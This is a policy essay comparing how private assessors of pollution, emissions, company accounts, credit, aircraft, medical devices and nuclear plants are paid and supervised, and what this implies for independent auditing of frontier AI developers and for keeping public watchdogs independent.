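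Charging the users of a rating also creates a bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that ratings favour the position of the paying investor, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the result. An insurer that commissioned AI assessments might similarly welcome a harsh finding that justified a higher premium.

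The rating studies give only modest support for changing who pays without making other reforms. The 1974 shift had a measurable but small effect, and researchers still disagree about whether it made ratings worse. The effect was much larger in Gujarat, where the reform also took away the client's choice of auditor and added checks.

### Competition for customers

Private garages test car emissions in New York State, which fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. The garages earn more from repairs. By one estimate, a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and owners are 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that failed their car.

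*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. As only 7% of cars fail, this means about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The increase was roughly three times as large for the first competitor, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about five or six competitors.

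Bennett and colleagues could not observe the cars' actual emissions, so they inferred leniency from pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age, mileage and location. Stations with many others nearby could have differed in ways besides the competition they faced, so the study also examined stations that test only their own fleet, such as a utility's or a police department's. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates were not higher when there were more stations nearby.

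A second analysis compared older and newer cars, which faced different rules. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's internal diagnostic checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, and newer ones with only one, so older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. The effect of competition appeared in the older cars and was close to zero in the newer ones. Fraud explains this pattern better than honest differences between neighbourhoods do.

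New testing stations reacted to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established stations did. Because the price was fixed, new stations could not attract customers with a discount, and most of the stations that closed had been testing for less than two years. A new AI assessor trying to win its first contracts could face similar pressure.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every station, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Despite this supervision, competition was linked to leniency. The threat of losing a licence probably restrained some stations, but it did not remove the reason to be lenient.

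Competition is unlikely to be the main cause of false passes. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail. An effect of one in a hundred per competitor explains only part of that. Even a garage with few rivals wants to keep its repair customers. The estimates may not apply directly to these newer tests, which are harder to manipulate than the exhaust-pipe tests in earlier research.

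Competition had a similar effect on credit ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Neither result refutes Hadfield and Clark's hope that competing assessors will develop better methods. The New York stations had to perform a prescribed test at a prescribed price, which left them little to compete on except service and leniency.

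Discretion near a pass mark makes the problem worse. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars that should have been at risk of failing under the new standard passed immediately after the change. Gujarat's auditors had likewise reported most of their particle readings as just under the limit. A developer or assessor with some freedom in how it runs a test has a similar opportunity to influence the result when a model is close to a capability threshold.

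### Public inspection of audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. The effect of these inspections is hard to isolate from US data alone, because every auditor of a listed company became subject to them at the same time as other accounting reforms took effect. But some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, so researchers can compare audit firms the board could inspect with those it could not.

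Compared with auditors the board could not inspect, those it could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before the inspections began. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so inspection by a foreign body made a difference even where auditors already had local supervision.

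Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, studied non-US companies that had no obligations to the board but shared an auditor with companies that did. Their financial reporting also improved after the board inspected that auditor. Inspection seems to change how an audit firm works in general, which would be useful in AI, where a government would have the resources to re-examine only a few assessments.

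This is the best evidence on the effect of supervision alone, because the client still chose and paid the auditor. But governments that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from those that admit them in ways that also affect their companies' accounts. The measures are also indirect. An auditor who issues more warnings may have become more accurate or only more cautious, and the defensive audits that Arruñada describes would produce some of the same figures.

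Aobdia, an accounting researcher, compared measures of this kind with the inspectors' findings. The inspectors can fault an audit for poor work even when the client's accounts turn out to be correct. An AI regulator could likewise judge assessors on the quality of their work, without waiting for accidents.

### What supply-chain auditors record

Many multinational companies require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions and have auditors visit the factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers around the world. It found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them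 were men.

The finding about payment agrees with the incentive condition, and the finding about repeat visits supports rotation. Training and team composition are unrelated to fees, so an honest assessor with no financial conflict can still miss a lot. Accreditation that tests only for independence would not identify such assessors.

Unlike Duflo and colleagues, Short and colleagues had no second measurement to show which violations the auditors missed. A supplier may have fewer violations on a repeat visit because it fixed the problems from the first one. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better or worse factories than other suppliers. In a later paper, *Code Contingencies*, Short, Toffel and Hugill acknowledge that it is unclear whether codes of conduct and monitoring raise labour standards at all.

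### Carrying the results over to AI

The Gujarat reform depended on a quantity that two people could measure. The engineers sampled the same chimney with the same method soon after the auditor, and the difference between the readings showed how wrong the auditor had been. There is no such reading for checking an assessor's judgment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A second team might choose different tasks or give the model better tools, and the two teams could disagree even if both were honest and competent. Paying assessors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the second team would conclude.

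A large part of an AI assessment is nevertheless factual. For example, a second team with access to the systems could have checked whether Anthropic's biological classifiers ran on the contractors' traffic. Such a team could also check whether a system card includes every test the developer ran and whether the published scores match the logs. The Gujarat package would work fairly well for facts like these. A regulator could pay assessors for accuracy on them and leave judgements about risk out of the pay formula.

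Planting weaknesses for an assessor to find could test the assessor's skill. This may be easier in AI than in a factory, because a developer can alter a copy of a model without affecting its customers.

The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem to overcome. If a reform cut the share of false findings as much as the one in Gujarat did, from 29% to 5%, and a regulator checked one important finding from each of five developers, the chance that all five were true would be 18% without the reform and 77% with it. A year without a false finding would therefore be only moderate evidence that the reform worked, and the regulator would first have to know which findings were true. The effect of competition in New York was so small that it took millions of tests to detect, so an effect of that size would be undetectable among AI assessors.

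Assigning auditors by lottery is also less effective when there are few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier model, a developer will eventually deal with all of them, so each organisation has reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation may be a stronger incentive in a concentrated market, but add that in recent US history even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

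An auditor needs more time to understand an AI developer than a textile plant. When clients take long to understand, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time. But in the supply-chain study, teams that had visited before recorded fewer violations, which is a reason to worry about long assignments. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the main assessor for several years and have a team with no history at the developer do the repeat checks. Rotation would not be enough on its own, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were misreporting on a large scale.

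An AI assessor also depends more on the company being assessed. Once inside a plant, an auditor can sample its waste water without much help, whereas an AI assessor needs the developer to provide models, logs and staff. Bonsall's argument about confidential information therefore carries more weight for AI than for bonds. A developer that resents its randomly assigned assessor could hand over only the legal minimum, so random assignment would have to come with a legal right to see specific things. It would also need a penalty that the regulator is willing to impose on developers that refuse an assessment, given how many plants in Gujarat failed to file.

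Truthful reports changed the behaviour of polluters in Gujarat because the regulator was already punishing the worst of them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off. Plants that expected only a mild response changed little, even though their auditors reported more honestly. An AI developer would also have little reason to change if an accurate report went to an agency that could not act on it.

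## Private assessors under public supervision in other sectors

Governments have relied on private assessors for decades in sectors where a mistake can ruin investors or kill people. Usually the assessed company pays and a public body supervises. The systems for company accounts, credit ratings, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power each either failed badly or grew out of an accident. They are therefore a biased sample, useful for studying how such systems fail and how lawmakers repair them, but of little use for estimating how often they fail.

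### Company audits

In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, gives those rules official force. The SEC (2003) recognised them as "generally accepted" after finding that the board met the criteria in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A company chooses and pays its auditor, who sees ledgers and contracts that investors never see and publishes an opinion on the accounts.

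Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had two reasons to be lenient with its client. Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting, Brundage and colleagues report, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. Its internal incentives also favoured keeping clients satisfied. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the sale of consulting to audit clients and created the PCAOB, the nonprofit board that inspects audit firms. The client still pays the auditor, but the PCAOB is funded mainly by pooled compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers.

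The PCAOB says it annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects most others at least once every three years. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, recounts an early decision not to name the companies whose audits were deficient in inspection reports. Investors can therefore learn that a firm did poor work, but not whether it did so at a company whose shares they own.

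PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that an audit firm has 12 months to address criticism of its quality controls, and that the criticism becomes public only if the board is not satisfied by then. Congress wrote this rule into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Inspection also helps auditors resist pressure from their clients, because they can point to the board's rules and the chance that an inspector will look. But it also gives auditors a reason to find out which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had a poor record, with deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits that inspectors examined for 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. The firm then hired a PCAOB associate director who had helped inspect it, and he brought the board's planning material with him.

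The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how senior staff used lists of audits due for inspection. They had colleagues revise the working papers for those audits after KPMG had already issued its opinions. This gave KPMG a way to improve its deficiency rate, which was supposed to measure audit quality, without doing better audits. The SEC also found that auditors had cheated on training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required. A few changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

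KPMG admitted the facts and paid the penalty. Courts also convicted six people of fraud, but none of the convictions still stood by March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). Prosecutors had concluded from recent court rulings that a regulator's inspection plan is not property under the wire fraud statute. Most of the six still lost their accounting licences. The PCAOB tightened its data security and opened an internal ethics tip line, while KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice and put independent directors on its board.

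AI assessors have the same weakness, since a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. A law on AI assessment should make leaking or misusing test plans a separate offence, because general fraud law turned out not to cover the equivalent conduct in auditing.

### The campaign against the audit inspector

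The PCAOB has been in political trouble since 2025. In May of that year the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the board and moved its work to the SEC, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The Senate's parliamentarian, who decides what may go into such a bill, ruled on June 19 that this provision would need 60 votes. Flook explains in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that 60 votes were almost certainly out of reach.

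Robert Pawlewicz, an accounting professor at the University of Richmond, had told CFO Dive months earlier that the new administration could make the board ineffective without abolishing it. He advised watching the board's 2026 budget, which the SEC approves. The SEC (2026) announced a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, with a 52% cut to the board chairman's pay. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described the fee that funds the budget as a tax on companies. Eight days later, the SEC (2026) named four of the board's five members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects. Someone with that experience knows where audits go wrong, so his appointment need not mean leniency, but it does little to reassure anyone who already suspected the board would be lenient.

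The SEC also began hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a possible sign that enforcement was moving away from the PCAOB. In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

In November 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting firms and still had an enforcement division. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the board had just split the division into five units, one of them named "super intelligence". The board's 2027 budget, which awaits the SEC's approval, is $350 million, about an eighth below the 2025 level. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) adds that the new strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that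 causes demonstrable financial damage. A similar policy for AI would mean waiting for an accident before taking enforcement action.

The inspection results of the four largest audit firms have improved sharply. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, asks whether the firms have improved their audits or the SEC has reined in the regulator. It concedes that any answer is speculative because the board's internal processes are not public. A falling deficiency rate can come from better audits, more lenient inspectors or, as at KPMG, a leak, and readers of the reports cannot tell which. They could if a second body repeated some of the inspections, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

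### Credit ratings

Regulators created much of the demand for credit ratings. From the 1930s, US banking regulators kept banks from buying bonds that rating agencies rated as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began using the ratings of a few "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital a broker had to hold. A company selling bonds therefore needed a good rating whether or not investors trusted the agency that gave it.

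Credit rating agencies wrote their own methods, and no public body set a standard for ratings. The agencies examined confidential information from the issuer and published a grade, and from the 1970s the issuer paid them. Congress did not require the agencies to register with the SEC until 2006, and the same law barred the SEC from regulating their methods. Registration began in 2007, after the agencies had rated most of the mortgage securities that soon failed.

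The few banks that assembled those securities could easily shop for ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Dishonesty may not explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no paying clients could have made the same mistake.

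In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the SEC to examine every registered credit rating agency once a year and told federal regulators to take ratings out of their rules. It also exposed agencies to liability as experts when a prospectus (the document that offers a security for sale) quoted their ratings. The agencies promptly refused to let prospectuses quote them. The SEC's rules required a rating in the prospectus for many asset-backed securities, so new issues stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. Arruñada's warning about defensive auditors fits this episode fairly well, except that the agencies went further and refused to be quoted at all.

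The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to deals, much like the lottery in Gujarat. The final law only required a study of the idea, and the SEC did not set up the board afterwards, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their deals.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of frontier AI in public procurement, and hope that insurers will ask for them too. This would give a young profession paying customers. But a developer that needs a certificate to win a contract will want one even if the audit behind it is poor, and the history of credit ratings suggests that official demand can keep assessors in business long after the quality of their work stops justifying it.

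### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for aircraft and must approve each design. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing held an authorisation covering its whole organisation. Under it, Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees, and the FAA supervised the arrangement. The employees had better access than any outside assessor could expect, but the public saw little beyond the certificate.

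The delegation grew until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also cite internal surveys of the employees who represented the FAA. Of these, 39% felt that their managers pressed them improperly, and 29% worried that they would suffer for raising a safety problem. Managers who put the manufacturer's timetable first often overruled specialists who objected.

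The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials lacked complete information when they approved the aircraft. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It limited delegation for safety-critical systems, strengthened protection for whistleblowers and required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing still employs them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. This was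 a manufacturing fault, and the 2020 reforms dealt mostly with how the FAA approves designs.

The two survey figures matter for evaluators embedded at AI developers. The developer doesn't pay these evaluators, which is a real improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but they would still work every day among people who want the model released. Whoever runs such a scheme could ask them the questions from the Boeing survey every year and publish the answers.

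### Medical devices in the European Union

EU law sets the safety requirements for medical devices and leaves most of the checking of riskier products to private companies called notified bodies. A national authority designates each notified body. The manufacturer chooses one from any member state and pays it. The notified body examines the design and the factory's quality system and issues a certificate, which lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. Most of what the notified body learns stays confidential.

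The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for years filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone described in its paperwork. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the company's quality system and announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the founder to four years in prison in 2013.

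Victims also sued TÜV Rheinland. One argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore argue that it had followed the rules even though it missed the fraud.

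The EU replaced those rules the same year with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. As a general rule, no lead auditor may audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help vet each notified body, so a lenient national authority cannot designate one on its own.

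The regulation also contains one of the few working rules against assessor shopping. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any application withdrawn from another notified body. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must inform the other notified bodies of the withdrawal.

Stricter vetting reduced the supply of assessors. Many notified bodies took years to qualify under the new regulation, and some never did. Manufacturers therefore queued for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028. A government that accredits AI assessors will probably face the same trade-off between strict vetting and supply from the start, with far fewer candidates for accreditation.

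### Nuclear power

A public regulator and a private industry body both inspect US nuclear power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the rules, licenses reactors, stations inspectors at every plant and publishes their findings. Utilities founded the private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a US nuclear power station is a member.

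About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant against standards that go beyond the legal minimum. Operators pay through their dues and cannot choose among assessors, because there is only one institute. INPO gives its report to the operator in confidence, though the chief executives of the member companies hear one another's grades at a yearly meeting.

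INPO cannot close a plant, and its influence is largely financial. The utilities own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Each operator also has good reason to care how the others run their plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to more than $100 million per reactor. Three Mile Island had also shown the utilities that an accident at one company could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

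Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers making repairs in 2002 found that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin steel lining. The NRC and INPO had both missed the corrosion. INPO issued principles on safety culture two years later, and the NRC began to pay more attention to it in its inspections.

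### The five systems compared

| | Company audits (US) | Credit ratings (US) | Aircraft (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Nuclear power (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A private board for accounts, the PCAOB for audits | The agencies themselves | FAA | EU legislators | NRC, with stricter industry standards from INPO |
| Who picks and pays the assessor | The audited company | The issuer of the bond | The manufacturer, as employer | The manufacturer | All operators jointly, with no choice of assessor |
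| What the assessor sees | Ledgers, contracts, internal controls | What the issuer supplies | Design and test data, from the inside | Design file and factory | The plant and its staff at work |
| What the public sees | The audit opinion and part of each inspection report | The grade | The certificate | The certificate and CE mark | NRC findings, but no INPO grades |
| Who can punish | PCAOB and SEC | SEC and the courts | FAA | National authorities | NRC, the insurer and other operators |
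| What failed | Enron, then the KPMG leak | Mortgage securities in 2008 | 737 MAX | PIP implants | Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse |
| What changed | Public inspection, then tighter data security | Yearly examinations, fewer official uses of ratings | Limits on delegation, FAA approval of individuals | Surprise visits, joint vetting of assessors | New management at Peach Bottom, more attention to safety culture |

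In the four sectors where the company picks its assessor, lawmakers responded to each scandal by adding supervision but left the payment arrangements unchanged. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, these reforms also let companies keep choosing their assessors. Legislators may have judged that supervision would be enough. More likely, companies and assessors both opposed taking that choice away, and nobody else cared as much.

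The assessors also depended heavily on what companies chose to show them. TÜV Rheinland read PIP's documents, and the rating agencies relied on data from the banks. The faults came to light through ruptured implants, defaults, crashes and a repair job. The way they came to light is the most worrying part of the record for AI, where some of the feared accidents would be catastrophic.

These systems offer conflicting evidence on how many assessors there should be. INPO has no competitors, so it has no reason to flatter an operator to keep its business, while notified bodies and rating agencies have that incentive. But if a single institute has a blind spot, the whole industry shares it, which may have happened at Davis-Besse.

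### Whether secrecy helps candour

Industry groups argue that people admit more when the findings stay private. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by a US Commerce Department agency, cites the software lobby BSA's claim that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, the assessments would be less thorough and uncover fewer problems. BSA's members would rather not publish, so its prediction needs independent support.

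INPO offers some evidence that confidentiality encourages cooperation. Nuclear plant operators let competitors' engineers inspect their plants and question their staff, which they might not do if the findings were published. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it allowed the NRC to withhold safety reports that INPO had provided voluntarily, partly so that INPO would keep providing them. But nobody has run a comparable industry with published grades, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Confidentiality also kept the public from learning of INPO's complaints about Peach Bottom during the years when management was ignoring them.

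The PCAOB's experience suggests that putting a deadline on confidentiality makes a large difference. When the board privately criticizes an audit firm's quality controls, the firm can keep the criticism private by fixing the problems within 12 months. The board's disciplinary cases are also confidential, but they stay that way until they end, however long that takes. National Law Review quotes the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, as saying that firms "slow roll" these cases to put off disclosure for years.

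The deadline works only if the board is hard to satisfy. A lenient board could accept a weak remedy, and the criticism would then stay secret permanently, so outsiders could not object. Publishing the number and general subject of the criticisms, and the share that firms fixed by the deadline, would reveal little confidential information and make leniency easier to detect.

Secrecy also seems less harmful when the findings reach someone with the power to act on them. INPO's grades go to an insurer that can raise premiums and to chief executives who would share the cost of an accident. At Boeing, employees' doubts went to managers who had a schedule to meet. Brundage and colleagues propose an arrangement similar to INPO's for AI, with a redacted report for the public and the full text for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They conclude from the practice of hiring friendly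 hackers to test a company's defences that keeping findings private gives the company a chance to fix problems, but that the findings should eventually become public.

The period would have to be much shorter than 12 months for AI, because a developer can replace a model several times a year. A dangerous, unfixed fault might justify telling the regulator immediately but the public only after the fix, since early publication could help an attacker.

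### What AI researchers borrow from these sectors

Brundage and colleagues treat financial auditing as both a model and a warning. They compare a system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to the internal controls that auditors test. The analogy helps explain why an outsider should see the evidence behind a system card, but it describes the work less well, because accountants check a company's figures against rules written by a recognised board, and system cards have no equivalent rules. NTIA observes that an audit without agreed standards may turn into an analysis of many factors, and cites one commenter who thought that auditors who face liability should be asked questions as close as possible to yes or no. Much of what matters about a frontier model could not be assessed with such questions.

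The proposed "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the PCAOB. In 2025 and 2026, the SEC changed the PCAOB's direction through its budget and membership, without having to reject any of its standards, which exposes a gap in the plan. Anyone who copies the design would have to decide who appoints the members and who sets the fee. The SEC controls both at the PCAOB, and it has been cutting the board back.

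Another of their lessons is that audits have a weak record at detecting deliberate fraud, so an AI scheme should either not promise to detect some kinds of deception or give assessors unusually deep access. The PIP case supports this, and also suggests that depth may matter less than surprise and a second source of evidence, since invoices are simple records. An assessor could ask a developer without warning for a week's server logs and compare them with what the developer says its safeguards do.

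They conclude from the 737 MAX that auditors must be independent of the company, and that a regulator without its own expertise ends up approving whatever it is given. Both conclusions seem right. They then argue that governments cannot match private salaries, which supports a private auditing industry under public oversight. But the FAA had delegated certification work partly because it lacked staff, and the same shortage left it unable to supervise its delegates. Private AI auditors would reduce the number of experts the government needs, but those experts would still have to be good enough to catch an auditor's mistakes. It would be odd to cite the 737 MAX in support of private assessment without also asking for better pay for the regulator's staff.

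They are more optimistic about supply because they think product testing shows that enough demand eventually produces qualified laboratories. But a few large organisations dominate that market even though it covers tens of thousands of product types, and frontier AI is a far smaller market. Medical device certification shows that queues can form when the law requires assessments before there are enough assessors. Bommasani and colleagues likewise cite consumer products and energy to support combining industry expertise with independent verification, but this does not settle how many verifiers a small industry can support.

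INPO serves a small industry with dangerous technology and scarce expertise, as an assessor of AI developers would, but nuclear operators had more reason to care about each other's safety than AI developers do. The law required nuclear operators to pay for each other's accidents, they bought insurance from a company they owned together, and for most of INPO's history they sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no comparable law makes one of them pay for another's accident. They do share some exposure, because a disaster at one could bring severe regulation on all. Brundage and colleagues give an example from food safety of how one company's failure can damage a whole industry. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, thousands of babies went to hospital, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at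 least a decade. The prospect of such a collapse had not prevented the contamination.

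## How public watchdogs are kept independent from government

Any government that creates an assessor of AI developers will have powers over it like those the SEC has over the PCAOB. Yet some public bodies regularly contradict the governments that fund them, partly because of their founding rules. These rules determine who appoints the leaders, who can remove them, who sets the budget, what information the body can demand and whether it needs permission to publish. A government that controls even one of these five things can often use it to curb the body's criticism, even if the body is well protected on the other four.

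| | Office for Budget Responsibility (UK) | National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Bureau of Labor Statistics (US) | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | President, with the Senate's consent; at most three of five members from one party | President, with the Senate's consent | Governments elect the leaders, who select the authors |
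| Removal | Finance minister, with the same committee's consent | By statute only for cause, but a court rejected this limit in 2026 | President, at any time | Governments can decline to re-elect the leaders |
| Budget | Treasury, for several years ahead | Congress, which sees the board's own request | Congress, through the Labor Department | Voluntary contributions from governments; authors work unpaid |
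| Information | Legal right to government information | Accident sites, wreckage and subpoenas | Surveys and state employment records | Mostly published research |
| Publication | No approval needed | No approval needed | Fixed calendar | Governments approve the summary line by line |

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Until 2010, British chancellors (finance ministers) were responsible for the economic forecasts behind their own budgets. An optimistic forecast made it easier to promise tax cuts. The Office for Budget Responsibility took over the forecasts that year. Under a 2011 statute, it also judges whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets, and it has "complete discretion" over how it does so. It is not allowed to analyse policies that the government hasn't adopted, which keeps it out of many arguments between political parties.

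The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) gets its legitimacy partly from Parliament, because the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. It also regularly publishes evaluations of its own errors, including years of overestimating productivity growth.

In September 2022, UK Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the OBR had offered him a draft. Government bond prices fell so fast that the Bank of England had to step in, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement. Pension funds that had borrowed heavily made the fall worse, so the missing forecast explains only part of it. A 2024 law now requires the OBR to assess very large tax and spending measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask it to.

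In October 2024 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) reported that, before its March forecast, the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets. The OBR had a legal right to this information, but it could only ask for what it suspected existed. The assessors of Anthropic's biological safeguards had the same difficulty because they never considered the contractor platforms. A law giving assessors access to AI developers' information should therefore also require developers to disclose, without being asked, anything that would change the assessor's conclusion.

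### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every US civil aviation accident and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it a separate agency in the 1970s because its investigators might have to conclude that the department's regulators contributed to a crash.

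Airlines and manufacturers help the US National Transportation Safety Board gather facts, but the board's staff and members decide the probable cause of an accident. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and explain any rejection. Courts may not admit the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded with investigators. The board's legitimacy rests mainly on its record of explaining accidents and on the evidence it publishes with its findings.

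By law, members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This protection did not stop the White House from dismissing Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in May 2025. The email dismissing him was brief and gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The Senate then voted 50 to 45 to give his seat to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

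In March 2026 the White House fired a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, alleging misconduct. Inman called the firing a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). In August, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the vice chairman's retirement could leave the board with three members, the minimum it needs to act. Major investigations take a year or more, so any effect of the firings on the board's findings would be slow to appear.

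### Official statistics agencies

Government statisticians depend more on professional norms than on legal protection for their independence. In 1994, the UN Statistical Commission adopted principles under which agencies choose their methods on professional grounds. US agencies also announce the release dates of major economic figures long in advance, so an official who wanted to delay bad news would have to do so publicly. But the law allows a president to remove the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics before the four-year term ends.

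On August 1, 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Revisions are normal because many employers answer the survey late, although these were unusually large. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless and said that commissioners see the figures only after staff have finished them.

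The bureau's staff kept publishing unwelcome figures. In September they reported 22,000 new jobs for August, and their preliminary annual revision cut the job count for March 2025 by 911,000. Trump withdrew his first choice of successor, E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, after economists and some senators opposed him.

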